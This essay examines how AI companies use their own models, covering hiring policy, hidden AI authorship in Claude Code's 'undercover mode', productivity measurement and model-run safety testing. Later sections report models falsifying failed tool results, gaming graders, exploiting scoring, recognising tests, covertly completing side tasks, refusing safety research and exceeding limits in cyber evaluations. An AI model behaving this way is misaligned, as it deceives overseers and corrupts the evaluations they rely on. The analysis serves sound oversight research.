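In February 2025 Fortune quoted an Anthropic hiring policy that encouraged people to use AI once they had the job but asked them not to use AI assistants while applying. Anthropic said it wanted to understand applicants' interest in the company without an AI system in between, and to "evaluate your non-AI-assisted communication skills". The rule covered every vacancy, including sales and policy jobs.

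The policy was still in force that May, when Fortune described the application form. Applicants had to answer yes or no to a question about the AI policy, then write 200 to 400 words on "Why Anthropic?"

By July 2025 Anthropic had relaxed its rules on job applicants' use of AI. Fortune reported that applicants could use Claude to refine their application materials, research the company and practise for interviews. They still couldn't use it in take-home assessments or live interviews unless Anthropic told them to. Anthropic said it would keep reviewing the policy as AI improved.

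Anthropic's original rule is compatible with selling an AI writing tool, although Fortune called it ironic. Anthropic reads an application essay mainly to learn about the applicant, and a model's help makes the essay less informative about that. Most office documents matter for their content, so it makes little difference who wrote the sentences. But some office documents serve both purposes. When a lawyer writes that she has considered a risk and accepts it, her colleagues need to know that she did consider it, and a well-written paragraph is no longer much evidence that she did.

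After the July change, Anthropic tested unaided communication mostly in the live interview instead of the written application. It may have done this partly because the rule is easier to enforce when an interviewer can watch the candidate. The rules show that Anthropic thought AI-written essays might mislead it, but not that any had.

### Whose judgement a message expresses

When a manager writes, "I'm worried about the launch date," her team can't tell from the words whether she has worried about it for a week or an agent found a late task in the project tracker and drafted the sentence. The team would reasonably respond differently in each case. OpenAI's data suggest that this matters most near the top of the company, where managers and executives use Codex more for collaboration and a sentence can change what many people do.

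A general label such as "written with AI" wouldn't help much at a company where nearly everyone uses AI. The manager could instead write, "Codex drafted this from the project tracker, and I checked the dates with both teams." Her readers would then know which parts to rely on. The note takes a few seconds to write, but it is true only if she has done the checking.

The same problem arises in public. In 2025 Anthropic ran a blog called Claude Explains, which a spokesperson described as a "demonstration of how human expertise and AI capabilities can work together". Futurism wrote that most posts seemed to be about coding and that it was unclear how much Claude had written and how much people had edited. Anthropic closed the blog after a few weeks and removed the posts without explanation. *Anthropic Discontinues Blog from AI Chatbot Claude* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that readers had complained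 about not knowing who was writing, and that more than 24 websites had linked to the posts.

Claude Explains carried the model's name, unlike most AI-assisted writing, but readers still couldn't tell how thoroughly a person had checked a post. They could follow a coding tutorial with some confidence if an expert had tested every line, but should have tested the code themselves if an editor had only corrected the grammar.

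Company reports can be clear about how models were used for measurement without saying whether a model helped write the text. Johnston and colleagues print the instructions they gave the models that sorted jobs and tasks, so that other researchers can criticise the method. In their acknowledgements, they thank four people for editorial feedback and don't mention a model. The accompanying post lists its author only as "OpenAI". Readers can't tell from this whether a model drafted any of the text. That hardly matters for the figures, but it matters more for a sentence about what they mean for the future of work, because somebody should be prepared to defend that judgement.

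### Hidden authorship in public code

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed human error in packaging a release and said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data. Developers quickly found a feature called "undercover mode", which affects how the tool writes when Anthropic's staff use it to contribute to software outside the company.

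According to an analysis by the independent developer Alex Kim (2026), the mode instructs the model never to mention Anthropic's internal codenames, Slack channels or codebases, or the phrase "Claude Code". Staff can force the mode on, but they can't force it off. The working feature isn't in the versions customers use, so it doesn't hide their use of Claude Code. Kim points out that when an Anthropic employee contributes to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, the contribution may give no sign that an AI wrote it.

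A comment in the code gives Anthropic's reason: "This guards against model codename leaks." Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that the company didn't respond when the magazine asked about the findings. The spokesperson's statement that the code became public through human error doesn't explain why the mode exists.

The comment gives a good reason for part of the mode. A codename in a public pull request could reveal an unreleased model. Kim told readers that hiding codenames was reasonable, but he objected to having the AI "actively pretend to be human". Protecting codenames doesn't require that, and it doesn't explain why the model must avoid naming a product that Anthropic advertises.

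The maintainers of an open-source project need to know how a change was made because it affects how they review it. They may want to read AI-written code more closely or ask whether the contributor understands every line, and some may not want such code at all. Anthropic could inform them without revealing a codename by attaching a fixed note to each contribution. The note would say that an AI coding agent wrote the code and name the employee who checked it, so maintainers would know whom to ask.

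## How companies measure their own reliance and speed

A company that uses its own models may want to know how much of its work they do and how much they speed up its progress. These can differ widely, because a model could write a whole program that turns out not to be useful, or save a month of work with one suggestion about an experiment. Anthropic and OpenAI have published measures of both, and Anthropic's estimates of speed also bear on which safeguards a new model needs.

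### Counting what people produce

Anthropic's eightfold rise refers to lines of code merged per engineer per day. According to Anthropic, the number stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and climbed faster in 2026. Because the rise followed four flat years, AI is by far the most likely cause, but the size of the rise is less certain. In its June 2026 essay, the company compares the present with 2021 to 2025 in one place and with 2024 alone in another. Since output was already growing in 2025, the two comparisons can't both give exactly eight, though both may round to it.

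Counting lines of code also measures quantity rather than quality, which is why Anthropic thinks the figure overstates the productivity gain. An engineer who fixes a fault in 20 lines has often done better work than one who needs 100, and she leaves less code for colleagues to maintain. The company says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the count, but an agent may still write long code. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed on its blog that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, the engineers there would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of very low-value code.

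Counting pull requests avoids the problem of long-winded code, but an agent can split one job into several requests. When Anthropic's engineering organisation adopted Claude Code, merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67%. Anthropic treats this as rough support for what its staff said about their own productivity. A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed. At the customer-support firm that He and colleagues studied, AI accounted for only part of the rise in pull requests.

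OpenAI also tracks the number of experiments per active experimenter. In August 2026 that number was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew a good deal over that period, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic has also asked its employees how much Claude affects their productivity, because none of these counts shows what they would have produced without AI. In the August 2025 survey, respondents estimated on average that Claude made them 50% more productive, compared with 20% a year earlier. About one in seven said it had more than doubled their productivity.

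Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* wasn't anonymous. The first item on the questionnaire is the respondent's name, so an engineer who considered Claude a waste of time would have had to say so under her own name to the company that sells it. Of the 132 people who replied, 68 answered a general invitation on Slack. The other 64 were among 207 people the researchers messaged directly, a response rate of 31%. Anthropic acknowledges that people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to take part, and that staff may have exaggerated its benefits.

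In almost every category of work, people reported on average that they spent slightly less time and produced considerably more. But some said they spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did. Others spent the extra time on more thorough testing, or on problems they would previously have abandoned. The averages don't show whether a task took longer because something went wrong or because people did better work.

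Anthropic repeated the exercise in March 2026 with a poll of 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless", so the estimate excludes projects they took on only because they had AI.

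Suppose an engineer used to spend a 40-hour week on important tasks. With AI, she spends 20 hours on those tasks and 20 on dashboards and tidying that would have taken 100 hours by hand. She has done 120 hours' worth of work in 40, so by that measure she is three times as fast. But if each hour's worth of the extra work is only 40% as valuable as an hour of important work, her output is equivalent to 60 hours of important work, or 1.5 times as valuable as before.

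METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, has tried to measure speed and value separately. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how AI changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. METR considers value the better guide to how much AI speeds up research, although it is harder for people to estimate.

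Anthropic's wording should have excluded the dashboards, but respondents may not have applied it strictly. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys tend to think of the tasks they do now that they have AI, which would raise their estimates. Anthropic accepts that many may not have thought carefully about the question, and it expects the true gain in March was "somewhat lower" than fourfold, but doesn't say by how much. Part of the difference from METR's results may still be real, because Anthropic's staff were rating a model that most outsiders couldn't yet use.

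METR's own sample has problems too. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and it paid about 70% of participants. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine published work from two of the seven and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

### METR's trials

A deeper problem with surveys is that people may not know whether AI has saved them time. In 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues at METR tested this with a randomised trial. They randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, so the tasks done without it showed how long such work normally took. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in established open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. When they could use AI, they mostly used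 the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Yet just after finishing the work, the developers believed AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

Anthropic replied in its 2025 study that its engineers avoid delegating in the conditions that seem to have slowed METR's developers, such as large codebases and a lot of unwritten knowledge. That is a good reason to think Anthropic's staff gained more than METR's developers, but it doesn't show that they are any better at judging the size of the gain.

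The models in the trial are now old, and METR has had trouble repeating it. From August 2025 it ran a larger version with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for new recruits was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to how much AI now helps.

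The trial ran into difficulty because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks that probably stood to gain most from AI, and METR thinks its estimates are likely to be too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made developers less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

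A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, supports this interpretation. It estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected, before the random assignment, to go much faster with AI. So developers had some idea of where AI would help, and if they held back the tasks where it would help most, they lowered the average speed-up measured in the trial. But nobody knows how much AI sped up the tasks that never entered the trial.

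Task times were also hard to measure, because a developer who starts an agent on one task and then works on another can't easily say how many hours the first one took. A trial of this kind would be even harder to interpret at frontier AI companies, where engineers often run several agents at once.

METR suggests shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. An AI company could organise one more easily than METR, since it already employs the developers and could assign some of them to work without AI for a week. It would lose some output but learn whether a fourfold estimate was roughly correct. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports such a trial in the studies described here.

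### Claude as the judge

Anthropic also uses Claude to assess Claude Code's work. A Claude model reads the record of a session and counts it as successful if the agent clearly completed the user's task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier.

This method can cover far more sessions than people could read, but it relies on the user to notice mistakes. If an engineer accepts a faulty change without looking closely, she won't correct it, and the session may count as a success. The fault might appear a week later, outside the record the judge read. The success rate could therefore rise partly because people check less, although a threefold rise in six months is large enough that Claude very probably did improve. Engineers could check the judge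 by grading a sample of the same sessions a month later.

#### The next-step test

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could make better research decisions than people. It used 129 Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, the researcher had taken a detour that delayed the investigation. Anthropic showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

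The 64% doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better research judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The test used only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, where many alternatives would have been an improvement. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like-for-like. In a footnote, it describes a further test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

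A rough calculation shows how much the selection matters. If e is the share of all moments at which the researcher's choice had room for improvement, the model's overall win rate would be:

W = 0.64e + 0.20(1 − e)

If researchers choose badly one time in ten, the model wins about 24% of the time. It wins half the comparisons only if they choose badly about 68% of the time. The real rate is uncertain, because the 20% figure combines results from several models and the two sets leave out moments when the researcher's choice was merely adequate. Still, a company that let Claude overrule its researchers because of the 64% figure could easily make its decisions worse.

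The contrast is probably exaggerated because the judge could see whether the researcher's step had worked or led to a detour, while nobody ever tried the model's suggestion. This could make the suggestion look better when the researcher's step had failed and worse when it had succeeded. The judge might also rate suggestions from a similar model more highly. Claude may have proposed some of the detours itself, since the researchers were working with it in these sessions.

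The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models faced the same kind of moment and the same sort of judge. The size of the improvement is uncertain, though, because with only 129 moments, chance could move either figure up or down by about eight percentage points. The test would be most useful if someone could tell during a session that the researcher was about to take a detour, which Anthropic doesn't address. She could then ask for Claude's advice at those moments and ignore it at others.

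Some tests don't need a judge because anyone can time the result. In one, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training, because its size depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

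### Hours of agent time

OpenAI has published a comparison of agent and human working time in its research organisation. In mid-August 2026, agents ran for about 25 hours for every eight-hour workday of human labour, a ratio of 3.1 to 1. Before June, total agent time had been less than total human time.

The ratio measures how long agents run, so it doesn't mean that each researcher has the equivalent of three extra colleagues. An agent that runs for three hours and produces nothing useful adds as much to the ratio as one that solves the problem in the same time. When OpenAI's engineer ran his request about the animation bug four times and kept one result, all four attempts would have counted. The ratio would fall if a new model did the same work in half the time.

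If researchers work five days a week, OpenAI's October figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day equals about eight per human workday. Agent time would then have grown more than two and a half times since mid-August, assuming OpenAI counted the same people and tools both times.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the measure. Its essay *The work now within reach* repeats the 3.1 figure and argues that more capable models give customers more work worth paying for. OpenAI charges for some products by usage, so more agent time can mean a higher bill for the customer whether or not the work was useful.

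The company's data on task success are more informative. A model classified researchers' tasks by how long a person would have taken and whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intervention might be a short clarification or a complete change of approach, so this figure doesn't show how much work people did. The success rates also exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Agents probably do better where success is easy to establish, so the true rates may be lower than the published ones.

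OpenAI also sorted the text its agents wrote for researchers by type of research work. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This fits the company's statement that people still set the priorities, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a one-paragraph plan can lead to thousands of lines of code.

A simpler sign of reliance is that posts have declined in one of the main channels where OpenAI's researchers ask other teams for technical help. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers also saw attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. People could exaggerate their use of agents in a survey, but they are unlikely to stop asking colleagues for help unless they are getting answers elsewhere, though the decline doesn't show whether those answers are right.

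### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale the index uses, which comes from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where no AI is involved, to AL5, where AI does the work without human involvement. At AL3 AI "collaborates", performing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

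By August, Claude was leading 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90%. Anthropic found no work that had reached AL5.

Anthropic built the index by having its own models rate work described in Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. The records may be a larger problem, because people tend to write down what they finished and leave out how often they had to step in. A short message such as "Claude fixed the data loader" could describe work at either AL3 or AL4. If Claude also drafted the message, a model would be rating work from another model's account of it.

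Sorting work into levels can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a team gradually goes from reviewing Claude's progress six times during a typical task in February to twice in August. If the raters place the line between collaborating and leading at three reviews, all of the team's work will have moved from collaborating to leading by August. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to dismiss for this reason, but it doesn't mean that Claude contributes 26 times as much as it did in February.

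The index also measures reliance but not speed. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and save people a lot of time, or save them very little if supervising it takes up most of that time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), therefore proposes tracking how much AI R&D is automated and how that affects AI progress and human oversight. Researchers at the University of Oxford and GovAI, a research group on AI governance, wrote the paper.

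Anthropic reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, and that an automated monitor screened every action before it took effect. Another system reviews agents' activity afterwards and flags around 100,000 session records a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of the most serious, or roughly one flagged record in 2,000. Whether that is enough depends on how well the automated reviews rank the cases, which the figures don't show.

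*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on this kind of automation as depending almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published more since the spring of 2026, but OpenAI's agent-workdays and Anthropic's index measure different things, so readers can't use them to tell which company relies more on its models.

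### Measuring the speed of progress

The most direct measure of speed is how quickly a company's models improve. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR's researchers to examine this, and let them interview staff and see internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR's review, published on November 5, found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

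Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that the recent rate of improvement was roughly double the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. The evidence includes Anthropic's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

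This approach doesn't depend on anyone's memory or on how many lines of code an agent writes. But the recent period lasts only about a year, so one unusually good model can change the estimate considerably. A point on the index may also represent different amounts of progress at different levels. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had been a speed-up of at least 1.5 times only six weeks earlier. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and risks.) The estimate in the card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models was about 1.7 times. Adding newer internal models raised it to about 1.9, so an outsider who could test only released models would have seen less acceleration.

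AI may also have caused only part of a doubling in the rate of progress. If it accounts for just over half of the extra speed, Anthropic would have progressed at almost 1.5 times the old rate without it, so AI sped up progress by about a third. If AI accounts for all of the extra speed, it doubled the rate. METR's central estimate is compatible with anything in between. Anthropic's staff were already using Claude during the earlier period, so the comparison leaves out whatever help it gave them then.

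Staff could still be right that they produce four times as much. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes the work that takes up 60% of the time needed to improve a model four times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times faster. The rest could easily include waiting for a large training run to finish. The 60% is invented, but the example shows that the poll's result and METR's don't have to contradict each other.

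Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a lot of the published report, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

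### When estimates decide on safeguards

Anthropic needs such estimates for safety decisions as well as publicity. Some developers have said they will apply stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds, and some of these thresholds concern how far a model could automate or accelerate AI research. Ordinary benchmarks can't easily measure this, so Anthropic has also consulted the people who use the model for research.

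METR notes that the earlier system cards, for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, used surveys of fewer than 20 people, while the card for Mythos reported the poll of 130, which Anthropic ran on Slack. If one researcher in ten had seen a model do something that mattered for a threshold, a random sample of 18 would include none of them about 15% of the time. A sample of 130 would almost certainly include some, but a larger sample doesn't help if most people misjudge the effect in the same direction.

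Employees' enthusiasm for the product may raise their estimates, but some may prefer a lower estimate when a high one could lead to restrictions on a model they have spent months building. Because surveys tend to overstate productivity, Anthropic can also argue for discounting a result that would cross a threshold. The argument may be correct, as it probably was for the fourfold estimate. Anthropic could make it more convincing by stating before each survey how large a discount it will apply and which result would change its decision.

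METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers about the gains across the company. These people can see more of the work than any one engineer, though a manager may be just as keen to release the model. An outside group could run the survey and keep individual answers from the employer, which would reduce the pressure on staff to overstate or understate the gains.

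METR also reviewed Anthropic's wider argument about Opus 4.6. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from that model, or a less capable one, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. The finding doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 was dangerous, since the conclusion could still be true. METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

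Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of the November review and of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company's models need stronger safeguards. METR's interval runs from 1.3 to 3 times, and people could reasonably call the top of that range dramatic and the bottom modest. McCandlish said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

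## Using a model to test models like itself

Before releasing a model, a frontier developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and for misalignment, meaning goals or habits that the developer didn't intend. The results help the developer decide which safeguards the model needs. At Anthropic, Claude models now do much of this testing, and at least once the model being tested helped repair the tests.

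### Where models help in a safety assessment

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, describes the process in detail. The main alignment test begins with people, who wrote about 770 short descriptions of situations in which a model might behave badly. An auditor model then acts out each situation. It writes the user's messages, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. Anthropic ran about 2,400 of these investigations on each model it compared. A Claude model scored every transcript on more than twenty qualities, such as flattery and deception. (One caption in the card names Opus 4 as the judge and another names Opus 4.5.)

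Claude Sonnet 4.5 also summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and then rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour, so a detail missing from a summary couldn't affect its rating. When staff tried out the new model in Claude Code, a monitor built on Opus 4.5 checked about 10% of the new model's actions, and Sonnet 4.5 helped people analyse the ones the monitor flagged.

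In two further audits, models also chose what to investigate. Twenty agents worked in parallel. A model then read their pooled findings and proposed twenty new directions, which another twenty agents pursued. Each audit ran for about fifty rounds.

Anthropic also gave Opus 4.5 access to internal messages and test results and asked it to assess the new model, Opus 4.6. Its assessment was that the new model had made progress but was too eager to complete tasks. Anthropic considered this largely fair, although it doesn't think Claude has the research skills to be an independent authority on such questions. People read hundreds or thousands of transcripts themselves, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy decided which safeguards to apply.

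### Opus 4.6 and its own tests

These tests depend on software that runs the model, records its answers and calculates scores. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, who were short of time, relied heavily on Opus 4.6 through Claude Code to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure", interpret the results and fix problems.

The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the software that measures its abilities. It didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it thought its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals of its own and had found no evidence of such goals in this model. But it warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and said it was developing ways to reduce the risk.

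Anthropic's appeal to its own findings is partly circular, since some of those findings may have relied on software that the model had helped to repair. The disclosure doesn't identify the tests involved or who reviewed the repairs. But the company had other evidence that probably didn't depend on that software. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests, and Anthropic's staff reported hundreds of observations from using the model at work.

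*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, praises Anthropic as more transparent than any other frontier lab but objects that the company acknowledged the circularity without resolving it. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describing most of the system card as Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. That is a fair description of who read the transcripts, but people wrote the scenarios and investigated many of the worst results by hand.

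### What later cards changed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, describes a more thorough check of its own alignment section. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, a near-final draft of that section and access to many internal Slack channels. Anthropic asked the model whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out concerns that staff had raised.

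Mythos Preview found no false statements in the draft but pointed out gaps. During training, Opus 4.8 had sometimes speculated about graders, the programs or models that score its work. The draft concluded that the speculation hadn't affected Opus 4.8's outward behaviour, and Mythos Preview noted that nobody had tested specifically for a model gaming its training. Anthropic published the review and agreed that better measurements would be ideal.

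This check has an advantage over outside criticism because the model can compare the card with what staff said in private. But it can't reveal a problem that nobody at the company discussed, and the reviewer's independence was easily compromised. When it wasn't told to avoid earlier reviews, Mythos Preview found its own review of the previous model's card in the company's records and wrote something very similar.

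Anthropic also expanded its automated monitoring to most internal use of the model, including test sessions. Human checking doesn't seem to have grown. The Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 cards both report that experts inspected "hundreds or thousands" of transcripts, but the first refers to hundreds of hours of expert time and the second to over a hundred hours. These figures are rough, so they are only weak evidence that expert time fell.

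Anthropic has continued to use models as judges. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour.

Anthropic had to revise a reassuring assessment of alignment risk within months. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated an earlier judgement that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. By September, in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company reported greater uncertainty after incidents in which models exceeded their limits during cybersecurity evaluations. The revision doesn't show that using models as testers caused the earlier confidence.

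### How one fault can affect both the behaviour and the score

Having a model fix the software used to test models like itself is riskier than having it fix an export button, because a fault in the model can affect both its behaviour and the measurement of that behaviour.

Suppose a test checks whether a model admits when a tool fails. The tool fails in 100 of 1,000 sessions, and in 30 of those the model makes up a result, so the test should report dishonesty in 3% of sessions. Some sessions also crash for technical reasons, so an engineer asks the same model to clean up the data. The model treats every session with a failed tool as a crash and removes all 100, so the test finds no dishonesty in the remaining 900.

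A model that tends to gloss over tool failures might well make this choice without trying to look honest. The numbers are invented, but Opus 4.6 did sometimes falsify the results of tools that failed. An engineer could make the same mistake, but she is less likely to share the model's weaknesses, so her errors should hide some faults and exaggerate others, while the model's errors could repeatedly hide its own faults.

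A model with goals of its own could also delete the sessions on purpose, and the code might look the same. The difference matters for choosing a remedy. A company can estimate how often honest mistakes occur by having someone else repeat part of the work, but a model that wanted to hide something might behave well whenever it expected such a check.

### Evidence of honest mistakes

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues, from reasoning rather than experiment, that unintentional mistakes alone could make a safety programme that relies on agents fail. Many tasks in alignment research have no clear standard of success and are hard for people to supervise. Agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and the company would then trust a misaligned model.

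Smaller errors have gotten through. After publishing the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic improved the software that detects cheating on two of its ability tests. The new software caught cases the old software had missed, including 11 on one version of a web-search test. Anthropic reran those problems without the leaked answers, and the model still solved eight. The corrections lowered the published scores by less than a quarter of a percentage point each. The card doesn't say whether Claude had worked on the original software, so this shows only that mistakes in such software can survive until publication.

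Favouritism towards Claude seems to be a minor problem in the stronger models. *Section 4b*, hugobowne's summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic tested whether models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. The effect was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, but the smaller Haiku 4.5 showed measurable bias.

Shared blind spots, which also weaken automated code review, are harder to rule out. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another LessWrong critique, objects that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from one model family, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. It adds that some conclusions are stated more confidently than the methods justify, though this doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. To settle this, someone would have to measure how often Claude judges miss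 problems in Claude's transcripts that people or another company's model would catch.

### Evidence of deliberate distortion

There is much less evidence that a Claude model has tried to distort its own assessment. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 4.6 had strategically tampered with its safety tests in a way that would affect the company's decisions. The UK AI Security Institute spent three working days testing whether the model would sabotage safety research and found no instances of it.

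Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of the institute's test interactions, compared with about 60% for its two predecessors. A refusal slows the work, but at least the researcher can see it.

The institute warned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when confident that it wouldn't be caught. Opus 4.6 was also better than its predecessors at recognising tests. Shown a pair of conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for guessing. Yet it mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5, so the lack of such a comment wasn't good evidence that it had mistaken a test for real work. In a separate evaluation, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out a suspicious side task unnoticed when told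 to do so, though this doesn't show that it would do so without being told.

Anthropic found that in roughly 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 considered how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. The company called this the most concerning trend in the model's training because it could mean that the model puts appearing to succeed ahead of succeeding. Anthropic found no increase in bad behaviour as a result. But this habit falls somewhere between an honest mistake and a plan, so a model could damage a test without having a hidden goal. If someone asked it to repair a scoring program, it might produce a repair that satisfied the person checking it but was still wrong.

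### Why companies use models anyway

Companies use models to read training transcripts mainly because there are too many for people to read. If there were 300,000 transcripts and each took five minutes, one person would need 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. In 300 hours, people could read 3,600 of them, or just over 1%, and without model readers the rest would go unread.

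Models may also be able to improve safety methods, and Anthropic tested this in an experiment that it published in April 2026. The research problem was whether a weak model can train a stronger one, which stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic measured success as the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (P − W) / (S − W)

Here W is the weak teacher's score, S is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and P is the strong model's score after training with the weak teacher. If the teacher scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means the strong model scores 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it scores 79.4%.

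According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of its researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. Claude agents then worked for five more days and recovered 97%, using about 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine agents took part, all running Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and they shared a forum and a server that scored their attempts.

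The comparison wasn't equal, because two people working eight-hour days for a week would have put in only 112 hours. The agents could also keep adjusting their methods to raise the score, and Anthropic reports that the agents sometimes exploited the scoring in ways the company hadn't anticipated. Both Qwen models in the experiment were small, and Anthropic acknowledged that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". People had also chosen the problem and designed the scoring.

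A second study, from August, tested more problems and looked more closely at whether the solutions worked in new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which involved Anthropic's fellowship programme, agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, without making the model much less capable. The best methods significantly reduced the faults, and also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the original.

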